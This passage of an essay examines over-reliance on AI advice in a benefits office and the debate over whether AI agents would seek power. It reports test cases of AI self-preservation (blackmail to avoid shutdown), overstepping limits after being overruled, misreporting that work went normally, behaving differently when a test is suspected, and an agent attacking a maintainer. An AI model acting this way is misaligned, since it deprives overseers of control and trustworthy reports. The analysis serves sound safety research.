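Green would instead put the burden on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act requires less. Public bodies will have to describe their oversight measures in an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, but they won't have to show that the measures catch mistakes.

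Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a suitable standard for such evidence. The benefits office could mix 100 wrong recommendations into a larger set of test claims. If officials catch 30, the office can expect review to remove about 30% of the software's errors. With 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, about 700 would get through. Allowing for chance in a sample of 100, the true number could be between about 610 and 790.

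Whether 700 wrong decisions is acceptable depends on how many the office makes now. If officials working without software decide 1,500 claims wrongly, the new system would be a large improvement, and a rule that demanded near-perfect oversight would harm claimants by keeping it out. If they get only 500 wrong, the office has no good reason to buy the software unless it can use the savings to correct more mistakes. Either way, the agency would have to defend a number in public, which is harder than promising to keep a human in the loop.

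A trial can also make the arrangement look better than it is. Officials who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully, and a trial of a few weeks can't show how they will behave after two years of mostly correct recommendations. The office would have to repeat the test while the system is in use, and be willing to withdraw the software if officials had stopped catching its errors. By then the office might no longer have enough staff who could assess claims without the software.

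## Which remedies for over-reliance work

If a test shows that officials catch only 30 of 100 wrong recommendations, the benefits office has to find a way to help them catch more. Most proposed remedies either change what officials see or give them more reason to check it. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, and the results are less encouraging than the arguments for them suggest.

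### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation could help a person see that advice is wrong. If the software gives the monthly income it used, an official can compare that figure with the payslips.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations of an AI's answers with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or answered questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, so the explanation made no real difference.

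On the beer reviews and the law questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier explanations failed to reduce over-reliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies, 731 people worked on mazes with an AI that suggested the exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

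The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits in small and medium mazes, but it reduced this over-reliance in the largest ones. Finding the exit without help took a long time there, but anyone could follow a coloured line and see whether it crossed a wall. A route written out as "left, up, right, up" did not help, because people had to work through it step by step.

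This is good evidence that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. But every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible sign that it was wrong, and few real explanations provide one. The benefits software could come close by showing the payslip entries it added up, which an official can check in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph about the claimant's "overall financial position" gives the official nothing to check.

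### Persuasive reasons at MIT Solve

Language models easily produce that kind of paragraph. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied how such paragraphs affect real decisions at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the study, 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons for it.

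Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. Seeing GPT-4's written reasons did not change how often screeners followed its recommendations to reject on factual grounds. But when the recommendation rested on a matter of opinion, screeners who saw the reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

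A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that AI recommendations improved decisions, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a 2026 version of the paper found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. Screeners who saw the reasons rejected more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance.

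The versions differ on whether the AI's reasons cancelled the benefit of its help, but neither reports that the reasons improved decisions. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time with or without reasons, compared with 54% among those who never saw its recommendations. The harm came from which recommendations people accepted. An "error" here means a disagreement with four experts about an early idea, which is less clear-cut than an arithmetic mistake.

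Adding explanations to an AI's prediction may also do more harm than good in some situations, according to DHInsights' report on a study in *Nature Medicine*. In the study, primary care doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions.

### Explanations that people choose not to see

An office could show the reasons for an AI's advice only to officials who click a button to see them. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) shows why this might not work. Participants (2,512 of them, according to Recruiting News Network) acted as loan officers for a private lender and decided who should get real loans of $10,000. An AI rated one applicant as low risk and another as high risk, and participants could choose whether to see the ratings and the reasons for them.

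In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped explanations about ten percentage points more often than participants with no stake in repayment. This gap almost disappeared when the explanations could not mention race or gender.

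These participants seem to have specifically avoided finding out that the profitable choice relied on discrimination. The explanations could have changed their decisions, because people who learned that the AI penalised women or non-white applicants were more likely to override it.

People also undervalued explanations when fairness was not at stake. In a second experiment, an AI labelled an applicant high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the applicant had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they could ignore the label if it was based on the gap. But they were willing to pay 25.6% less for it. The amount rose only when Chan explained this reasoning to them.

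### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing the work so that people have to think before they accept advice. The best-known version makes them record their own answer first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three forcing designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

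| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people were still right far less often than those who had not seen its advice. Forcing also barely changed overall accuracy, because people rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%.

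### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

In a trial published in November 2026, doctors did not benefit from making their own decision before seeing the machine's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They counted 18 final-year medical students as physicians, and another 19 participants were doctors still training as specialists.

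The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound waves from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the physicians who gave their own answer first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

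The judge-first group's first answers did not become clearly less accurate over the four blocks, even though participants had heard the recordings with the mismatched pictures before giving them. Harder recordings and the mismatch therefore explain little of the decline in the group's final answers. Many participants evidently answered correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer.

Most physicians did not realise that the AI was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by then physicians could have got every answer right by doing the opposite of what the AI said.

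The results suggest that deciding first did not protect the doctors, but they are not strong enough to conclude that it made them worse. The groups' results changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but with 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points. Schlicker and colleagues also note that real faults may be subtler than a fall to 0%, and that doctors normally know more about a patient than one sound.

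### Why forcing helped with meals but not with heartbeats

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In both experiments, wrong advice from the machine still led people to miss many correct answers, even when they had to think first. Buçinca and colleagues found an improvement over people who saw explained advice immediately, not over people working alone.

The tasks also differed in how easily people could check the advice. When the simulated AI was wrong about a meal, it had overlooked an ingredient that was visible on the plate, so anyone who looked again could find it. A doctor who hears a faint murmur and then sees the machine's reading of "normal" can replay the sound, but may be just as unsure the second time. Deciding first gives people their own opinion, but not necessarily a reason to prefer it to the machine's.

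The claim of 96% accuracy probably made this worse. Each time the AI disagreed, a physician who believed the claim had reason to think the error was more likely their own. The judge-first group lost confidence in their first answers even though their accuracy did not fall, perhaps because they took each disagreement as a correction. No experiment has separated these explanations by changing one feature at a time between the two tasks, so they remain plausible guesses.

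They do suggest that the remedy would be useful where the official can check the answer. An official who has added up the payslips before seeing the software's total can settle a disagreement by adding them again. The official has no such check for hardship fund decisions and may back down, as the physicians did.

Adding forcing to another remedy doesn't always help either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI steered people towards a recommendation. People with no protection followed it 71.7% of the time. Feedback during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%, but feedback combined with forcing gave 63.0%, which was not clearly better than no protection. None of the versions made people better at flagging manipulation, so the feedback may just have made them warier in general.

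### Arguing both sides and admitting doubt

Analysts in the farming cooperative experiment mostly heard the case for one option, so an obvious remedy is an adviser that argues both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites a fact-checking study in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers after seeing evidence for and against the claim. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words supporting each reading of a review. This seemed to reduce over-reliance in a pilot study, but did not clearly improve accuracy in the main experiment.

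For the hardship fund, two-sided advice may be the best remedy, since most of the others only work when a question has a right answer. But the software still selects the arguments, and it could give three strong ones for refusal and a weak one for payment. The office could test for this by randomly varying which side is presented first and which is better developed, then counting how often the decisions change.

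Another remedy is to show the machine's confidence alongside its advice. This helps only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that advice given with 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants sensibly set a confidence threshold, often between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the AI. But everyone with AI help saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the figure contributed. In the meal experiment, adding a confidence figure to uncertain suggestions produced no clear improvement over explanations alone.

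Showing a machine's confidence also doesn't help people catch the mistakes the machine makes with high confidence, and may make those mistakes harder to catch. An official who reads only the claims marked "uncertain" will approve a wrong refusal marked 99% confident.

### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag to test whether the screener notices. A benefits office could test its officials with deliberately wrong recommendations, though this is still a proposal. Okoone suggests a similar test for companies. The dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into coding sessions shows that planted errors can measure attention, but not whether they would keep officials attentive for years.

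Planting errors among the claims gives officials more reason to check the software's advice. If the software is wrong in 0.5% of claims, an official who handles 200 claims a day encounters one error a day. If the office plants four more, the official encounters five. Immediate feedback on each planted error would also show officials what they miss. In 25 working days the office would have 100 test cases for each official, enough for a rough estimate of how many errors they catch.

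Planted errors have several weaknesses. The office can only plant mistakes it has thought of, and officials may learn to recognise the planted ones while still missing real ones. The office must also stop any planted refusal from reaching a claimant, and count the good recommendations that officials reject.

The heart-sound trial suggests no longer relying on the person handling the case to notice that a system is failing. The AI made five mistakes in 20 recordings. A system that was really 96% accurate would do that badly in only about one in 1,000 sets of 20. A hospital could spot this pattern by comparing the AI's answers with later scans, but a doctor between patients has little chance of noticing it. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting such failures, using tools that track performance across many patients.

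### Rotation and practice without the machine

Rotating supervisors is meant to reduce fatigue. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command less often late in a session, so moving people to other work sooner might help. That evidence is indirect, and each new supervisor needs time to learn what the agent has been doing.

Practice without the machine is meant to counter the loss of skill. The office could hide the recommendation on one claim in 20, chosen at random, and have officials decide these claims from the documents. It could also use these decisions as the independent sample it needs to measure the software's error rate. The proposal is sensible, but the evidence on lost skill doesn't show how much practice is enough. One claim in 20 may be plenty of practice at adding up payslips but far too little for a rare kind of claim, which an official would then decide unaided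 only once every few years.

Another reason to keep having doctors decide first is that it gives them practice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making independent judgements may preserve diagnostic skill, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their trial. A remedy that catches few errors today might therefore still leave doctors able to work without the AI in ten years, although the trial was far too short to test this.

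### Paying people to be right

Payment for accuracy has better evidence. In the fourth maze study, with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. Payment combined with immediate feedback also brought Shaw and Nave's participants closer to appropriate reliance. But in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, people said "I don't know" less often when they had AI, and payment reversed little of that drop.

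In the loan experiment, participants who earned a bonus when loans were repaid avoided the explanations that might have revealed discrimination, because the bonus depended only on the lender's profit. A benefits office that rewarded officials for preventing overpayments would likewise encourage them to accept doubtful refusals.

Accountability, meaning that people expect to justify their decisions to someone, costs less than bonuses and has some support from earlier research on automation bias. It works only if the reviewer asks for the reasons behind a decision. If managers question officials only when they override the software, officials have another reason to defer to it.

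### Counting both kinds of error

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that are quick to check | Reduced over-reliance in large mazes | Many mistakes leave no visible sign |
| Fluent written reasons | No better decisions at MIT Solve | People rejected more promising entries |
| Deciding first | Helped with meals but not heart sounds | Time, and more good advice rejected |
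| Arguments for both sides | Mixed trial results | The machine still picks the arguments |
| Stated confidence | Mixed trial results | No help with confident mistakes |
| Payment and feedback | Less wrong advice accepted in trials | Someone must know the right answer |
| Planted errors | Proposal with indirect support | Officials may learn to spot the fakes |
| Rotation, practice without the machine | Proposals with indirect support | Staff time |

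A 30-second wait before each recommendation would take up 100 minutes a day for an official who handles 200 claims. People may also resent the effort. An analysis of more than 100 studies, described in Communications of the ACM, found that people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. In the meal experiment, participants found the forcing designs more complex but were not clearly less willing to use them, so annoyance may be a smaller obstacle than designers fear.

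The more serious drawback is that a remedy can lead people to reject good advice, and a trial that reports only over-reliance will not show this. Suppose officials accept 80% of the software's wrong recommendations and reject 2% of the right ones, and a remedy changes these figures to 40% and 6%. If the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 claims, and rejecting its advice always reverses the decision, the remedy halves over-reliance but raises the number of wrong decisions from 59 (40 wrong recommendations accepted and 19 right ones rejected) to 77 (20 accepted and 57 rejected).

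With software that is wrong in 200 of 1,000 claims, the same remedy would reduce wrong decisions from 176 to 128. In general, a remedy like this reduces mistakes only if:

error rate × fall in wrong advice accepted > (1 − error rate) × rise in right advice rejected

Here the remedy does more good than harm only when the software's error rate is above about 9%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but they rarely are. If a wrongful refusal can make a family lose its home, while the office can recover most overpayments, the office should give more weight to wrongful refusals.

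It also assumes that people who reject wrong advice then get the answer right, which many in the meal experiment did not. When the AI was wrong, people with forcing chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement only 9% of the time, compared with 3% for those who saw the advice at once. An office therefore has to check whether final decisions are correct, as well as how often officials disagree with the software.

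The benefits office doesn't have to use the same remedy for every claim. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of complicated claims and far fewer simple ones. Requiring officials to decide before they see the recommendation would then slightly reduce mistakes on complicated claims but add to them on simple ones. The office could require this only for complicated claims, as long as a person decides which claims are complicated.

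## Does losing control require a machine that wants power?

Someone might think these remedies address a fairly minor problem, because officials can correct the benefits software's mistakes and switch it off if it becomes a nuisance. The software has no ambitions, so it wouldn't try to stop them.

There is a serious argument that machines would not try to take control. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) suggests that people fear desire in a machine more than intelligence. People who make the argument agree that desire is what matters, but say that machines have no desire for power.

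### The argument from absent desire

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made this argument for years. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans have both intelligence and a drive to dominate rivals because they evolved through natural selection, a competitive process. A designed system could have the intelligence without the drive. Pinker compares the fear of a robot uprising to worrying that jet planes, which now fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize cattle. In an earlier essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he blamed such fears on people projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

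The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) and added evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. The drive for dominance therefore seems to depend more on how animals compete for mates than on how intelligent they are.

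The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The desire to dominate evolved in some animals because it helped them survive and reproduce.
2. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they lack the desire to dominate unless people give it to them.
4. A machine would try to take control from people only if it had that desire.
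5. Machines therefore won't try to take control unless people make them want to.

The second step is sound, and many of the people most worried about AI accept it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a version of it the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Pinker is reassured that a clever machine need not want power, but Bostrom is alarmed that it need not care about people either.

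The first step is also broadly right, although two species are weak evidence for a general rule. Some of Pinker's supporting claims are out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build artificial general intelligence, and several large companies now openly pursue it. But the five steps don't depend on that claim.

The fourth step is the weakest, because wanting power for its own sake is not the only reason to seek it. People often seek things as a means to something else. Most adults open a bank account, for example, though few enjoy having one.

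### Power as a means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces the idea mainly to Steve Omohundro's work in 2008 and Bostrom's in 2012. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated it by pointing out that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The machine therefore has a reason to stay switched on, even if it doesn't fear death.

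Suppose the benefits office replaces its advisory software with an AI agent that can act on its own and has one goal, to clear the backlog of claims by December. If managers shut it down in October, some claims will remain. Delaying the shutdown would therefore serve the agent's goal, as would getting more computers or stopping officials from reopening files. The agent could pursue all of these plans without wanting to rule anyone.

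Pinker argues that scenarios of this kind, in which a machine pursues a harmless goal too literally, are self-refuting because a machine clever enough to carry out such plans would also be clever enough to understand what people meant. Language models do understand instructions far better than the programs of 2018 did. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it, as Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation implies. The agent could know that the managers care about fair decisions and still aim only for an empty backlog.

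### Three times in four

Bostrom's thesis concerns what would be useful for a wide range of goals, which is hard to assess from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of it into a theorem. They cite Pinker, LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines as human, and set out to show that power-seeking can arise without any human-like instinct.

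A small case shows how. An agent has two buttons. One shuts it down for good, and the other keeps it running and lets it choose later between three outcomes, A, B and C. Nobody knows the agent's goal, so suppose that the value it places on each of the four possible endings is an independent random draw from the same range. Each ending is then equally likely to be its favourite. Shutdown is the favourite one time in four, so keeping its options open is the best choice three times in four. With n outcomes to choose from instead of three, the share is:

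share of goals that favour staying on = n / (n + 1)

With 99 outcomes, staying on is best for 99% of goals.

The theorem also covers agents whose goals are not random draws. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 10, A at 6, B at 3 and C at 1. This agent would choose to shut down. But those four numbers can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways, and only six of them give shutdown the 10. In the other 18, the agent would choose to stay on. Turner and colleagues proved that a similar pattern holds in a broad class of environments. Whatever the starting values, at least as many rearrangements favour the option that leads to more outcomes as favour the other. They use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" goals make it best to seek power.

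An agent's power in a given position can be defined, roughly, as how well it could do from there, averaged across the goals it might have. Suppose the value it places on each outcome is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1. After shutdown only one outcome is possible, so the agent averages 0.5. If it stays on and can pick the best of three outcomes, it averages 0.75. Staying on therefore gives it more power in this sense, although it places no value on power itself.

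The video game Pac-Man is similar. The game ends if a ghost catches the player, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other positions. Most ways of scoring the game would therefore favour staying alive, even those that are nothing like the real score.

The theorem covers only agents that always find the best plan in a fully visible world with a finite number of states. The result about shutdown also assumes that they care about the distant future as much as the present. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no reason to keep later options open. Even a perfect planner may not choose the route that gives it the most power, because that route can be a detour. In one of the paper's examples, the more powerful option is best for only a third of random goals.

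Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that designers usually try to choose good goals rather than random ones. The theorem still refutes the fourth step, even if it doesn't predict what real machines will do, because it shows that an agent can have a good reason to seek power without desiring it.

### What follows from random goals

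How often an agent would act on that reason is much less certain. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random goals, and still finds that much less follows from this than Bostrom thought. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would be useful to most people, but few try to become one because the attempt takes a lot of time and usually fails. Similarly, an agent told to bring milk from the shop as soon as possible would only lose time by gathering resources first.

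A penalty for staying on can change the result in the two-button case. Suppose each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and people's attempts to stop the agent lower the value of staying on by 0.5. Staying on is then the best choice for only about 27% of goals, down from 75%.

The agent must also be able to choose between the outcomes later. If it stays on but chance picks A, B or C, random goals favour staying on only half the time. This follows from Gallow's proof that, in one-off decisions, random goals are equally likely to favour either of any two options.

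Gallow finds that agents with random goals who make a series of decisions tend to favour options that leave less to chance and options that allow more choices later. In many cases they also tend to favour keeping their present goals, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires this. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology.

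An option that leads to more choices can also be more dangerous. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Because playing leads to more possible choices, an agent with random goals that commits to a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, if nothing else distinguishes the two.

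Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, a bias towards keeping options open could make an agent slightly more likely to act against people but still very unlikely to do so.

### Why trained systems differ from random ones

Developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random, and much of Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concerns what follows from that. Thorstad, a philosopher, separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power, and the strongest is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad, for example, has plenty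 of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

One of his objections is to the counting in the theorem. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a place the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep in various ways. If Dreamland contains 100 distinct states and the agent can settle in any of them, it offers 100 outcomes, compared with three in the ordinary world. By the reasoning of the two-button case, about 97% of random goals would favour Dreamland. If so, designers could solve the shutdown problem by telling machines about Dreamland.

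A clever machine would probably value the 100 states alike because they are nearly the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine would do. The three-in-four figure depends on counting A, B and C as separate outcomes and shutdown as one, and someone else could divide them differently. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on counting outcomes, but an agent may still have a use for power.

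Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about real agents from the rearranged values. Suppose a person values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make the person a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Upbringing and moral learning push people towards the first set of values, and training could do something similar for machines.

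Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was put somewhere with many keys. Another, rewarded when it could see few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. These were simple systems making small mistakes. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly. It refused for sensible moral reasons.

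That refusal is weak evidence, because a good answer in conversation doesn't show what a system will do when it has tools and a deadline. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory of power-seeking from perfect planners to systems that learn. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a later argument by Krakovna and Kramar that an agent whose learned goal fits its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it notes that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't generally aim at the reward used to train them. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether leading models treat shutdown as something to avoid.

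Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that machines will permanently disempower humanity. Even if that argument fully succeeds, smaller losses of control remain possible. For example, an agent that quietly stopped officials from reopening files would take control from the office, though this would be far less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

### How much power is within reach

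Tarsney defends what he calls a "grain of truth" in instrumental convergence. He defines power as the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra power would help with every possible goal, the agent is almost certain to choose that option and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

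Most real choices are harder to rank because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will prefer. An agent content with almost any outcome mainly wants the power to prevent a few disasters, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the few outcomes it likes. Predicting either agent's choice requires some knowledge of its goals.

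An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would serve almost any goal. Where many people and organisations hold power, seeking more is usually risky and means giving up other things. The backlog agent is in this second situation. It might delay its shutdown by a week, but managers who noticed would probably remove it and never use it again. Tarsney's analysis therefore gives little reason to expect a power grab from an office system, and more reason to worry about a future system that could overpower everyone. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

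### Motives learned from human writing

Another objection is to the third step of the reassuring argument. Language models did not evolve, but they learned from text written by people who did. That text contains ambition, jealousy, fear of death, and many stories in which computers fight to stay switched on. A model trained to continue such text might reproduce what a frightened or ambitious person would do, even without the biological circuits that Pinker and others have in mind. Someone it threatened would have little reason to care whether its motive was real or copied.

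Human writing also contains a great deal of cooperation, and people generally admire leaders who give up power peacefully more than those who cling to it. Developers then train models further to be helpful and follow instructions. So learning from people is a reason to expect some human-like behaviour, but not domination in particular. Researchers have to look at what models do, because evolutionary history can't settle which motives a model will reproduce.

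### What developers have seen models do

In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in simulated workplaces, including blackmailing a person to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing such behaviour in those tests. The blackmail tests don't establish that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", a claim the historian Yuval Noah Harari made at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to Quanta Magazine. A model might threaten someone to protect an unfinished task, or because a threat usually comes next in such a story.

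*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers. In one simulation, a model working on an AI research project had objected to a planned experiment, but its human colleagues decided to go ahead anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The 11 other models hid their interference in only one of 220 runs. They also interfered and told the team, in as many as 13 of 20 runs for one model.

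These models disobeyed instructions, and Gemini was also often dishonest, but this isn't clear evidence that any of them wanted power. In one run, Gemini explained that it had "prioritized my own assessment of the experiment's safety and validity" over the project leader's instructions. A model's account of its own reasons may be unreliable, but this one fits what Gemini did. Gemini blocked one experiment it objected to and gained no lasting position or resources.

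In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors. That looks more like excessive obedience than a wish to be in charge. In another run, it helped at first but then warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. These opposite errors are hard to explain by a steady desire for control.

Lynch and colleagues also describe a real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain a widely used software library rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. The most likely explanation is that the agent was pursuing its task with no regard for him.

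The test results don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios as they went, partly against particular models. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that it might be in a test, and models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

Recklessness and a desire for power can lead to the same harmful act, so it is rarely possible to tell from a single incident which one caused it. Suppose the backlog agent gives itself access to the payroll system. If it did so because a claim required a salary check, it was reckless with its permissions. If it did so because broader access would help it clear claims faster, it was seeking power as a means. A desire for power itself would show if the agent kept collecting access after the backlog was gone, when no task required it. None of the cases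 Lynch and colleagues describe clearly fits that last pattern.

Tighter permissions and a better-designed task could do a lot to control a reckless agent. They would be less reliable against an agent that wanted power for its own sake, because it would have a reason to look for ways around them.

A machine that acts against people is more dangerous when they have stopped checking it. In one of the cases where Gemini secretly interfered, it first reported that the work had gone normally. The truth came out only when the simulated project leader asked specifically whether the run had used the approved material. If she had accepted the report because the system was usually reliable, she would have approved a result her team had not chosen.

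### Control that people hand over

Even if all the objections fail and no machine ever tries to take control, people could still lose it. For example, an official who approves 200 refusals a day without reading them has given up control to software that doesn't want anything. Nothing about primates or elephants shows that control can be lost only when a machine tries to take it.

In the early days of computing, the mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger in "what man makes of" the machine. The introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes this remark with approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a passive loss of control that doesn't require a hostile machine either. Researchers who warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence little by little as machines take over their roles, also don't assume that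 any machine seizes power.

Tarsney gives an example of power that nobody seized. A group of friends orders a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that they would accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He uses the example to show that one agent can have power without reducing another's. It also shows that an agent's power can come entirely from other people's deference. The benefits software has much the same kind of power if officials accept every recommendation, except that it doesn't defer to them in return.

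Pinker writes in Popular Science that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He may well be right, but people who defer to a machine are already cooperating with it.

Defenders of the argument could answer that Zador and LeCun were writing about accidental takeover by machines, not about people delegating too much, and that they named other risks, including job losses and AI weapons. On this view, delegating too much is a human mistake, and Zador and LeCun wrote that in the worst case "we will have only ourselves to blame". This is a fair reading. However, they also wrote that the robots "will remain under our command". Their argument gives a reason to think the robots won't rebel, but it doesn't show that anyone will be directing them.

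People can take back control from a machine that has no wish to keep it. A benefits office, for example, could switch off its software tomorrow, and the software would not resist. This makes over-reliance less frightening than a hostile takeover. But to take back control, people must notice that something is wrong and still be able to do the work themselves, and both become less likely the longer they go without checking the machine's advice.

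Pinker would probably answer that people test technology before they rely on it and keep adjusting it afterwards. Many organisations do, and they withdraw plenty of bad software as a result. But Robodebt and the Post Office's Horizon software both stayed in use for years despite well-founded complaints. The institutions that ran them, not the systems themselves, resisted correction, and their reasons had nothing to do with a machine wanting anything.

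## How deference could empty final human control

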